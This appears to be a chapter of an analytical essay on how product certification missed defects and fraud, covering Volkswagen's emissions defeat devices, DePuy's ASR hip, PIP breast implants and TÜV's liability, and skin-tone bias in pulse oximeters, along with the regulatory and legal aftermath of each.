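The regulators' most effective tool was the annual certificate. Volkswagen needed approval for its 2016 diesel models, and the EPA later wrote that the company admitted the truth only once it was clear the agencies would not approve those cars without an adequate explanation. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told CARB staff that the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. The company formally admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, and the public learned of it on 18 September, when the agencies issued the notices described in CARB's *EPA, California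 Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Volkswagen had sold the cars since 2008, so detection took about seven years. Outside researchers needed little money to find the gap between test and road emissions, but they could not make the company explain it. Regulators could withhold a certificate until Volkswagen did so, without first having to prove fraud.

The same regulators had approved these cars year after year. They also had reason to know that carmakers might cheat this way, because the US government had sued Volkswagen over earlier defeat devices in 1973. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in that case, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (2015), but this evidently did not deter it permanently.

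Regulators quickly found more cheating once they varied the test. The EPA announced on 25 September 2015 that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. By 2 November it had accused Volkswagen of fitting a second device to cars with larger, 3.0-litre engines. CARB (2015) had tested two such models, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, using non-standard driving patterns.

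Even a small change to an emissions test can greatly increase how much a car emits. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a diesel car through a modified version of the old European test, always keeping its speed less than 14 km/h from the official one. The car emitted 3.24 times as much NOx as on the official test.

### What the fraud cost

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre ones. The total was about $20 billion for roughly 590,000 cars. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees.

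Owners did well compared with the customers of Intel or eClinicalWorks, since many could sell their cars back to the company and receive compensation as well. But the main victims were the people who breathed the exhaust, and they received no individual payments, though nearly $3 billion of the settlement money went to projects meant to offset the pollution.

This harm to third parties also helps explain why competition did so little to stop the cheating. Drivers could not smell the difference and had no personal reason to measure it, and weaker emission controls helped Volkswagen sell a car that people liked. Even after the scandal, Volkswagen sold more than 10 million vehicles in 2016 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker.

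### Other makers' cars

Many other diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A year before Volkswagen's admission, ICCT (2014) gathered road tests of 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit for NOx. Most of the European data came from members of an official working group that was preparing road tests for the European Union, so people close to the regulators already knew about the gap. In 2016 the UK transport department tested 37 popular diesel models and found a similar gap, but it found no software like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars.

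High emissions on the road do not prove that a carmaker broke the law. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's illegal device from loopholes that let companies follow the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose. Some makers, for example, reduced emission controls in cold weather and argued that this protected the engine.

US authorities also pursued other companies. West Virginia University tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. Fiat Chrysler agreed to settlements worth about $800 million in 2019, and its US arm pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, agreed to pay US authorities $1.5 billion in 2020, and the engine maker Cummins accepted a $1.675 billion penalty in 2023. Neither Daimler nor Cummins admitted wrongdoing.

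Rival carmakers could have bought a Jetta and repeated the West Virginia tests at trivial cost, but there is no public record of one reporting Volkswagen to the regulators. Those whose own cars had high road emissions would have invited the same scrutiny by doing so.

Europe corrected its emissions test. From 2017, new models had to pass a new laboratory cycle and a road test that measured emissions with portable equipment.

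### The English group claim

Car owners in England have so far gained little from about 1.6 million claims against 16 manufacturers. Volkswagen settled a separate English case in 2022 for £193 million. The other companies contested the claims, and the court chose 20 sample cars made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën between 2012 and 2017.

On 10 July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations. The outcome depended on the meaning of "defeat device". The claimants argued that the term covered any setting that made emission controls less effective in normal driving. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court adopted the manufacturers' narrower reading, which requires the device to sense some feature of the test and to have the purpose of making the controls work better during it. Both sides agreed that the law did not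 require these cars to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

Only two of the alleged devices met this definition. A later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), summarises how they worked. A coolant control in a Mercedes ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the official test. Some Peugeot-Citroën cars had a fuel-injection mode that switched on in conditions matching the test's motorway phase, but it operated for just one second in a road test. By the claimants' count, a wider definition would have covered 12 of the 20 cars.

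Courts in the European Union have generally taken a wider view of which engine settings are prohibited. Cockerill declined to follow an influential ruling by the EU's highest court, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), so the same setting could be illegal in Germany and lawful in England. But she held that buyers can sue a manufacturer for damages if their car has a prohibited device, which the companies had disputed.

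Cockerill refused permission to appeal in October, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Constable allowed a trial on damages to go ahead against Mercedes alone. Mercedes argues that it owes buyers nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). The carmakers want more than £120 million from the claimants towards their legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

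### What would have exposed the products sooner

The official tests did not catch eClinicalWorks, NextGen or Volkswagen. People with daily access to the software exposed the two health-record vendors, and outside measurement exposed Volkswagen. The health-record whistleblowers worked for customers, so they could see the product in use and owed the vendors no loyalty. Volkswagen's engineers knew far more about their employer's fraud than Delaney knew about eClinicalWorks, but their objections stayed inside the company for years.

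Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help because anyone could buy or rent one, measure its exhaust emissions and compare them with the legal limit. To check a health-record system, a researcher would have needed a working copy, realistic patient data and perhaps the vendor's permission to publish. This probably explains why the software cases depended so heavily on people who already worked with the product.

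Testers could have caught all three companies, but each case required a different change to the test. The tester of eClinicalWorks's software would have had to ask about drugs outside the published script. Detecting NextGen's alleged substitution would have required testing the copy installed in a clinic. Changing the speed pattern might have been enough to catch Volkswagen, at least until engineers wrote software to recognise a wider range of tests.

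Fixed tests are still worth keeping, because road measurements vary with traffic, weather and the driver, and Cockerill found none of the methods for isolating the effect of one engine setting entirely satisfactory. A regulator can keep the fixed test for comparing products and add surprise checks to catch gaming. But if the law sets no limit for ordinary use, a company that fails a surprise check may have broken no rule. European law set no such limit for the cars in the English case.

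## Hip and breast implants that were certified and then failed

Health-record software and diesel cars had to pass a test, but a hip implant can reach American patients without a clinical trial, as the ASR hip did. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made the ASR in two versions, both with a metal ball turning in a metal cup. In the resurfacing version, the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone. In the total hip, the ASR XL, the surgeon replaces it with a ball on a stem. About 93,000 patients received one or the other between July 2003 and August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

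### Clearance by equivalence

Since 1976 US law has in principle required the riskiest devices to get *premarket approval*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the maker's evidence that the device is safe and effective, which usually includes clinical trials. But Congress left a much easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological features, or different ones that raise no new kind of safety question and leave it as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers can often show equivalence with laboratory tests alone.

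The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small differences can add up from one device to the next. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had long since abandoned.

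The FDA cleared the ASR XL in this way in 2005. *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants Timeline* (2012), by New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, dates the clearance to January 2008, but that must refer to a later clearance, because American complaints about the hip date from 2006. The hip had already received European certification in January 2003 and Australian approval that October.

The resurfacing version had no suitable predicate, so DePuy had to run a clinical study and apply for premarket approval. The FDA rejected the application in August 2009, partly because patients had high levels of metal in their blood. The ASR XL used the same cup, but the FDA had cleared it without clinical data, and it remained on the American market.

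### What DePuy claimed and what the registries counted

DePuy sold the ASR hip as durable, with a touted lifespan of at least 15 years, according to BioSpace's *Australian Regulators Criticized for Waiting Three Years to Recall DePuy, Inc. ASR*. US state attorneys general later alleged that DePuy had advertised that 99.2% of ASR XL hips were still in place after three years. The joint registry for England and Wales reported that 7% had been replaced by then, almost nine times the share the advertisement implied.

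A joint registry is a database of nearly every joint replacement in a country. Its main measure is the *revision rate*, the share of implants that surgeons have had to replace within a set time. The table shows five-year rates. The Australian figures come from the national registry, as reported in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* and in a registry paper quoted by DangerousDrugs.us (2013). The English and Welsh figures come from DePuy's recall announcement, as reported by MedCity News (2010).

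| Registry and version | ASR | Comparable hips |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Australia, ASR XL | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| England and Wales, resurfacing | about 12% | – |
| England and Wales, ASR XL | about 13% | – |

The Australian registry published its first concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006, three years after the launch. In 2007 it classed the device as an outlier, meaning that its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing implants combined and that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It named both versions as outliers in 2008 and 2009, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*. The registry for England and Wales first reported high rates in 2009.

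DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia at the end of 2009, blaming weak sales. In March 2010 it sent surgeons a notice that more patients than expected were needing second operations, according to *Recall of medical devices*, from Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August, after new figures from England and Wales. It said then that its earlier evaluations had shown the ASR "performing in line with other devices in its class", which is hard to reconcile with three consecutive years of Australian reports.

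Detection therefore took three or four years, and correction took another three. BioSpace repeats a newspaper's claim that about 5,000 Australians received the hip after their regulator first had solid evidence against it. That number is probably too high, because only about 5,600 Australians ever received one, but thousands of patients in other countries certainly received the hip after that point.

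### Why registries could see it

Individual surgeons had too few patients to judge. At the Australian rates, a surgeon who fitted 30 ASR XL hips and followed every patient for five years should expect about three revisions, compared with one for an ordinary hip. But there is a 22% chance of seeing one or none, and in practice a patient in pain may go to a different surgeon for the second operation. The Australian registry had recorded 4,406 ASR XL hips. For that many, the same rates would produce about 410 revisions instead of 150, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

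Regulators had complaints about the ASR XL hip but did not know how many had been implanted. The FDA received 12 complaints in 2006, 87 in 2007 and 239 in 2008, according to a timeline by the law firm Moriarty. Sales could have been rising too, and doctors report only some of the failures they see, so the complaints could not show whether the ASR was worse than other hips.

A registry also has to deal with patients who die or who had their operation too recently. It works out the risk for each period separately, using only the hips it was still following at the start:

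revision rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of hips still under observation when a period begins, and *d* is the number that surgeons revise during it. In an invented example, surgeons revise 20 of 1,000 hips in the first year. Only 500 of the remaining 980 were implanted long enough ago to be followed through the second year, and surgeons revise 10 of those. The two-year revision rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. Dividing 30 revisions by 1,000 hips would give 3%, which is too low because it counts the 480 hips not followed through the second year as unrevised.

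The comparison isn't a randomised trial, so differences between surgeons or patients could have affected it. DePuy at first blamed surgeons' technique, but several hundred surgeons were unlikely to be making the same mistake with only one brand. The risk did vary by patient, and was highest for women and for smaller implants. Counting only revisions also made the ASR look better than it was, because registries miss implants that are failing but still in place. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that blood tests could reveal trouble in patients who felt no pain.

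The United States had no national joint registry at the time, so American patients depended on warnings from countries with much smaller populations. The Australian reports were public, and American hospitals could have read them. But hospitals generally buy the implants their surgeons ask for. In September 2007, DePuy paid $84.8 million to settle allegations that it had paid surgeons to use its products, much as NextGen allegedly rewarded customers for recommendations.

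### What the lawsuits added

Litigation forced the release of internal documents, though it did not detect the problem. At the first trial, in Los Angeles in early 2013, jurors saw an internal analysis from 2011 which estimated that almost 40% of ASR hips would fail within five years, about three times the rate DePuy had announced with the recall. The analysis suggests that patients who still had an ASR were in more danger than the company had told them. Because it came after the recall, it does not prove that DePuy knew the true rate while it was selling the hip.

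The jury awarded the patient $8.3 million for a defective design, though it rejected the claim that DePuy had failed to warn of the risk. A Chicago jury sided with DePuy in the next case. In November 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 American patients whose implants had already been removed, typically around $250,000 each before lawyers' fees. In 2019 it paid 46 states $120 million over its advertising of the ASR XL and another metal hip, without admitting wrongdoing.

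This result was far better for the patients than what customers got in the software cases, but it came more than three years after the recall, and most patients had needed a second major operation to qualify.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

These patients could sue only because the FDA had examined their hips lightly. The 1976 law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict under state law can amount to such a requirement, because it holds the maker liable for not designing a safer device. The lawsuit fails if a federal requirement displaces the state one, which is called *pre-emption*.

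In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process. The court reasoned that this process compares a device with an older one and does not require a particular design, so a state verdict against the design would not conflict with a federal requirement. It noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

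*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The device had premarket approval, so the maker could not change the design in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the patient's claims could not proceed. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, whereas the FDA has to consider the patients it helped as well. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after earlier device scandals and had given no sign that it meant to take away their right to compensation.

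Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design. But they usually have to describe the breach before they can demand the company documents that would contain the evidence.

There is a decent logic to giving more protection after a stricter review. The trouble is that the protection attaches to the type of approval, which can be a poor guide to how much evidence lies behind a particular product. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart leads reached the market in 2004 as a modification of an approved device, without a clinical trial of their own. Medtronic recalled them in 2007 because they could fracture, and in 2009 a federal judge dismissed patients' claims on the strength of *Riegel*. (Medtronic later paid $268 million to settle while the patients were appealing.)

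If the ASR XL had taken a similar path, most of its patients would probably have received no compensation, and the internal estimate might not have become public. Anyone designing a scheme that offers legal protection in exchange for certification, including the schemes proposed for AI developers, has to decide how thorough the review must be to justify losing both the compensation and the information that lawsuits can provide.

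### PIP and the missing gel

Patients who can't sue the maker, or can't collect from it, may seek compensation from the certifier. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required certification by a *notified body*, a private, government-authorised organisation that the maker chose and paid. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

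From October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap silicone gel instead of the approved gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French medicines regulator discovered the substitution on a visit in March 2010, more than seven years after it began. PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and its founder later went to prison for fraud.

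TÜV's job was to check PIP's quality system and, from 2004, the design file for the implants. TÜV Rheinland stresses in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it never tested an implant and that the rules did not require it to. It also announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming, much as Volkswagen's software turned on the emission controls when it detected a test.

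But PIP left one trace of the fraud in its records, because it deleted purchases of the cheap gel without inventing purchases of the approved NuSil gel. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel and made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

### How the courts divided

PIP's insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women needed a solvent defendant, and many sued TÜV.

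One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany, and her case reached the EU Court of Justice. In *Schmitt* (2017) the court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the maker's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all necessary steps to find out. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017) explains that such bodies may be liable to patients, though the court left the conditions to national law.

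German courts have consistently found for TÜV. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), the court accepted that a certifier's duties exist partly to protect patients, so a careless certifier can owe them damages, but no German claimant won on that basis. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last of which became final in 2023, and says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

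French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned the decision in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018. In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a parallel case with 13,456 eligible claimants (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205 whose papers did not establish that they had the certified model.

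In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV's auditors had inspected PIP's purchasing department in November 2004, and the absence of any gel purchases that year was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. But the appeal court had contradicted itself by blaming TÜV for implants going back to 2001, before the fraud began, so the Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), the Cour de cassation's rulings of January and June 2024 again treated certifiers as potentially liable.

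The two countries applied the same European rule but disagreed about whether TÜV had the kind of evidence that triggers the duty to investigate. TÜV argued that nobody could have spotted the shortfall without a complicated reconciliation of orders, stocks and production across PIP's many products. That would be a fair defence for a shortfall of 10 or 20%, but it is much weaker for a year with no purchases and record output, particularly when a call to NuSil would have settled the matter.

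Individual awards have been modest. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023) reports that a French appeal court granted 13 women an average of €16,555 each. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, according to *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (Implant-Register, 2024). With so many claimants, the total could be large. In its accounts for 2025, TÜV Rheinland (2026) set aside €216 million for pending court cases and recorded an equal sum as due from its insurers. The discussion of its earnings doesn't name the cases, but PIP seems the most likely explanation. If the insurers pay, TÜV will be deterred less than the sum suggests.

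Europe now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years. The German certifiers' association, TÜV-Verband, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that a proposed reform would largely abolish these visits. Its members earn money from them, so it isn't neutral, but the French judges thought a surprise visit would have exposed PIP.

### Whether lawsuits discourage useful devices

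Lawsuits produce documents and compensation, but critics argue that fear of them may also keep useful products off the market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found some support for this worry in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), a study of companies that supplied plastics for implants. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had sold the maker a small amount of raw material. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed suppliers further, and several stopped selling to implant makers.

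Galasso and Luo compared patenting in implants with patenting in other medical devices before and after this shock. Implant innovation fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly. The suppliers sold so little to the implant market that they had little reason to stay in it. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998. Certifiers might likewise refuse risky clients, or charge much more, if the damages they faced were far larger than their fees.

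Suing device makers themselves seems to have a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) matched lawsuits with new products from leading device companies. After litigation, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the same category of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices.

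Fewer launches are a loss only if the missing products would have been good, and we can't tell that from counts of products and patents. The ASR hip was a new product, and most of its patients would have done better with an older model.

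## Pulse oximeters that read less accurately on darker skin

PIP deceived the body that certified its implants, but makers of pulse oximeters are not known to have deceived anyone. Their devices could pass the official accuracy test honestly, but the test could not detect that many of them tend to read too high on dark skin, which can make a patient who is short of oxygen look healthy. Researchers had published evidence of this by 1990, and the FDA first warned doctors about it in 2021.

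### How an oximeter turns light into a number

A pulse oximeter is a device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Healthy people usually have 95% or more. The most accurate method, analysing blood drawn from an artery, is slow and painful. An oximeter gives a reading in seconds, so doctors rely on it to decide who needs oxygen.

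A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger, and a sensor measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, so slightly less light reaches the sensor. The device compares this dip in red light with the dip in infrared, then converts the ratio into an oxygen saturation reading using a formula that the maker worked out from tests on volunteers.

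Melanin absorbs some of the same red light as haemoglobin, which the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) gives as the likely source of the error. In principle, skin pigment should cancel out because it doesn't pulse. But *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, a 2025 study of live pigs, supports the APSF's explanation. It found that red-light absorption in pigmented skin changed less as oxygen levels fell, so a formula that ignores this would give readings that don't fall far enough.

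### An average that hides a group

Makers state accuracy as a *root-mean-square error*, or A_rms. They lower the oxygen level of healthy volunteers in a laboratory, take arterial blood samples, and compare each sample with the oximeter's reading at that moment:

A_rms = √(average of (reading − true saturation)²)

For any group of volunteers, this combines the *bias*, which is how far the readings are too high or too low on average, with the random scatter around it:

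A_rms² = bias² + scatter²

The FDA usually limits a fingertip device's root-mean-square error (A_rms) to 3 percentage points. Suppose a maker tests ten volunteers and takes the same number of readings from each. For the eight with light skin, the readings are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. For the two with dark skin, the standard deviation is the same but the readings are 4 points too high on average. The squared error averages 4 in the first group and 20 in the second, so the overall A_rms is √((8 × 4 + 2 × 20)/10), or about 2.7. The device passes, although the A_rms for the dark-skinned volunteers alone is about 4.5. A dark-skinned patient whose true saturation is 88% would get a reading of 92% on average.

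Real biases are usually smaller than this, but they can still matter when doctors act on a cut-off. If a patient has a true saturation of 91%, the device has a scatter of 2 points, and patients should seek help at 94% or below, then without bias about 7% of readings would be above 94% and falsely reassuring. If the device reads 1.5 points too high on average, about 23% would be. This bias raises the A_rms from 2.0 to only 2.5, so the device would pass even if the maker tested it solely on people for whom it had this bias.

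### What researchers knew before 2020

In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared oximeter readings with arterial samples from 29 Black and 25 white patients on ventilators. Errors of more than 4 points were more common in the Black patients (27%) than in the white patients (11%). Other early studies found no effect, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*.

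The next important evidence came from the kind of laboratory that tests oximeters for their makers. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested devices from three makers on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. At true saturations of 60% to 70%, the readings were about 3.6 points too high for dark skin and 0.4 for light. The same researchers confirmed the problem in 36 volunteers in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007). But the bias was greatest below 80%, where a patient is in obvious danger whether the oximeter shows 70% or 74%, so readers could reasonably have thought the error would seldom change a decision.

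The FDA's 2013 testing guidance shows that the agency knew skin colour might matter. It called for at least 200 paired readings from at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two who were "darkly pigmented", or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are far too few to measure a device's bias in a group, and a device could pass on its average accuracy across all volunteers. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024) notes that the FDA later acknowledged such studies were too small to detect differences between groups.

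Some people who counted as darkly pigmented did not have very dark skin. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) tested each device on enough dark-skinned volunteers to meet the FDA's minimum, judging skin colour by eye. When they measured skin colour with an instrument, the groups for nine of the 11 devices fell short of that minimum.

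### The 2020 study

During the Covid-19 pandemic, oximeter readings helped decide who got a hospital bed. In August 2020, the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas drew attention to the old research in an essay in *Boston Review*. That December, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that finally made the problem widely known.

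Sjoding's team used existing hospital records of patients who had received an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which many doctors would find acceptable, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
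| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Adjusting the Michigan results for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation made almost no difference.

The study had weaknesses. A patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes, race is a crude substitute for skin colour, and the data combined readings from many makers' devices. However, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals.

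The most careful test so far avoided the first two weaknesses. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) studied five cheap models that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. They took readings from 903 intensive-care patients immediately before drawing blood, and measured skin colour with an instrument. For the same true oxygen saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the model.

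That small shift greatly increased the number of missed cases. When the true saturation was 92% or less, between 8% and 62% of readings on dark skin, depending on the model, were above the scheme's 94% cut-off for seeking help, compared with 1% to 27% on light skin. The best model for dark skin missed fewer cases than the worst model for light skin, so a buyer with these figures could have avoided much of the danger, though with more false alarms.

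The official accuracy measure, A_rms, would not have given buyers that information. All five models read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the true value. As a result, A_rms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

### The makers' replies

Masimo, a leading American maker, objected that Sjoding's team had pooled devices from different companies. The objection has some force, because an average over all makers can hide a good device. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, the company's researchers reported no clinically important difference in accuracy between 39 Black and 36 white volunteers. But the volunteers were healthy, and the patients who most need an accurate reading often have poor circulation, which weakens the pulse signal.

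Masimo employees examined this in a second paper, *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry* (Sharma, Barker and colleagues, 2024), which split the same volunteers' readings by the strength of blood flow. An earlier independent study, *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023), found that when blood flow was weak, the two oximeters it tested missed low oxygen in 1.1% of cases for light skin and 21.1% for dark skin. Poor circulation may explain why hospital studies find larger effects than laboratory studies do, but the effects are no less harmful.

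Some independent work supports the sceptics. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 hospital patients in Australia and New Zealand that found no effect of skin tone, though its researchers judged skin tone by eye.

### Whether patients received treatment late

In 2022 Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues linked the error to delayed Covid-19 treatment. They measured the bias in 1,216 patients who had both kinds of test, then used it to estimate the true saturation of thousands of others. By their estimate, doctors recognised eligibility for treatment at a 29% lower rate in Black patients than in white patients. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* also cites work that links the error to delays in giving oxygen.

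Researchers have found it harder to show how much this affected patients' health. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which pools earlier studies, finds the evidence on treatment suggestive but too limited and inconsistent for firm conclusions. Patients with undetected low oxygen fare worse, but they may also be sicker to begin with.

The error can also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, because doctors often use falls in oxygen to judge its severity. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night, and oximeter-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer of these events in Black than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

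### What regulators did

The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and missed its own deadline for new draft guidance. It published the draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), in January 2025. The main changes from the 2013 guidance are large:

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | at least 10 | at least 150 |
| Paired readings | at least 200 | at least 3,000 |
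| Darker-skinned volunteers | 2, or 15% if more | at least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| Limit on the difference in bias between groups | none | 1.5 points above 85% saturation, 3.5 points at 70% to 85% |

The last row matters most, because a maker could no longer offset a bad result in one group with good results in another. Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit is still too high, since the differences they measured were no larger than that and led to many missed cases.

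The FDA still has not finalized its draft guidance on oximeters. In its plan for fiscal 2026, the agency put the guidance on a list of documents ["under construction"](#), below its two priority lists.

That plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, gave no date for it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the guidance is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. A final version would not be legally binding, but makers usually follow such guidance to get their devices cleared.

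The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards regulators in many countries use, moved faster. Its previous oximeter standard required readings from only ten people and relied on A_rms alone. Its April 2026 revision, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), lowers the permitted A_rms, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, and makes companies measure how bias varies with pigmentation. A 2025 draft of the revision set the minimum at 24 volunteers, including six with dark skin, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The FDA's figure is much higher, at 150.

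### The clinic that sued

Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, that mainly serves people of colour, wrote to companies that made or sold oximeters and asked them to improve the devices and disclose their limits. None replied, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In November 2023 the clinic sued, asking a state court to stop sales of the devices or require warnings (Roots Community Health Center, 2023).

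 The defendants included the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens as well as Masimo, Medtronic and GE Healthcare.

Medtronic settled about a year later and agreed to give hospitals in California labels and brochures about possible errors on darker skin, MedTech Dive reported. The companies did not disclose the full terms. The distributors Veridian, Gurin and Zewa also settled. Masimo and GE Healthcare were still contesting the case at that point.

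A warning helps doctors to be cautious, but it doesn't make the reading more accurate. Patients would find it hard to win compensation, because they would have to prove that their oxygen was low when the oximeter showed it was fine, and that evidence exists only if someone took an arterial sample at the time. The makers' published accuracy figures were also true as averages, leaving little basis for a false-advertising or whistleblower suit.

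### Whether accuracy won customers

Companies have recently begun to compete on accuracy across skin tones. In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance for a new system, which it promotes as more reliable for diverse patients, and also mentioned the new ISO standard. Philips received clearance for a new sensor in July (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). Philips advertises an A_rms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, which is a good figure but does not by itself show how the error differs between groups.

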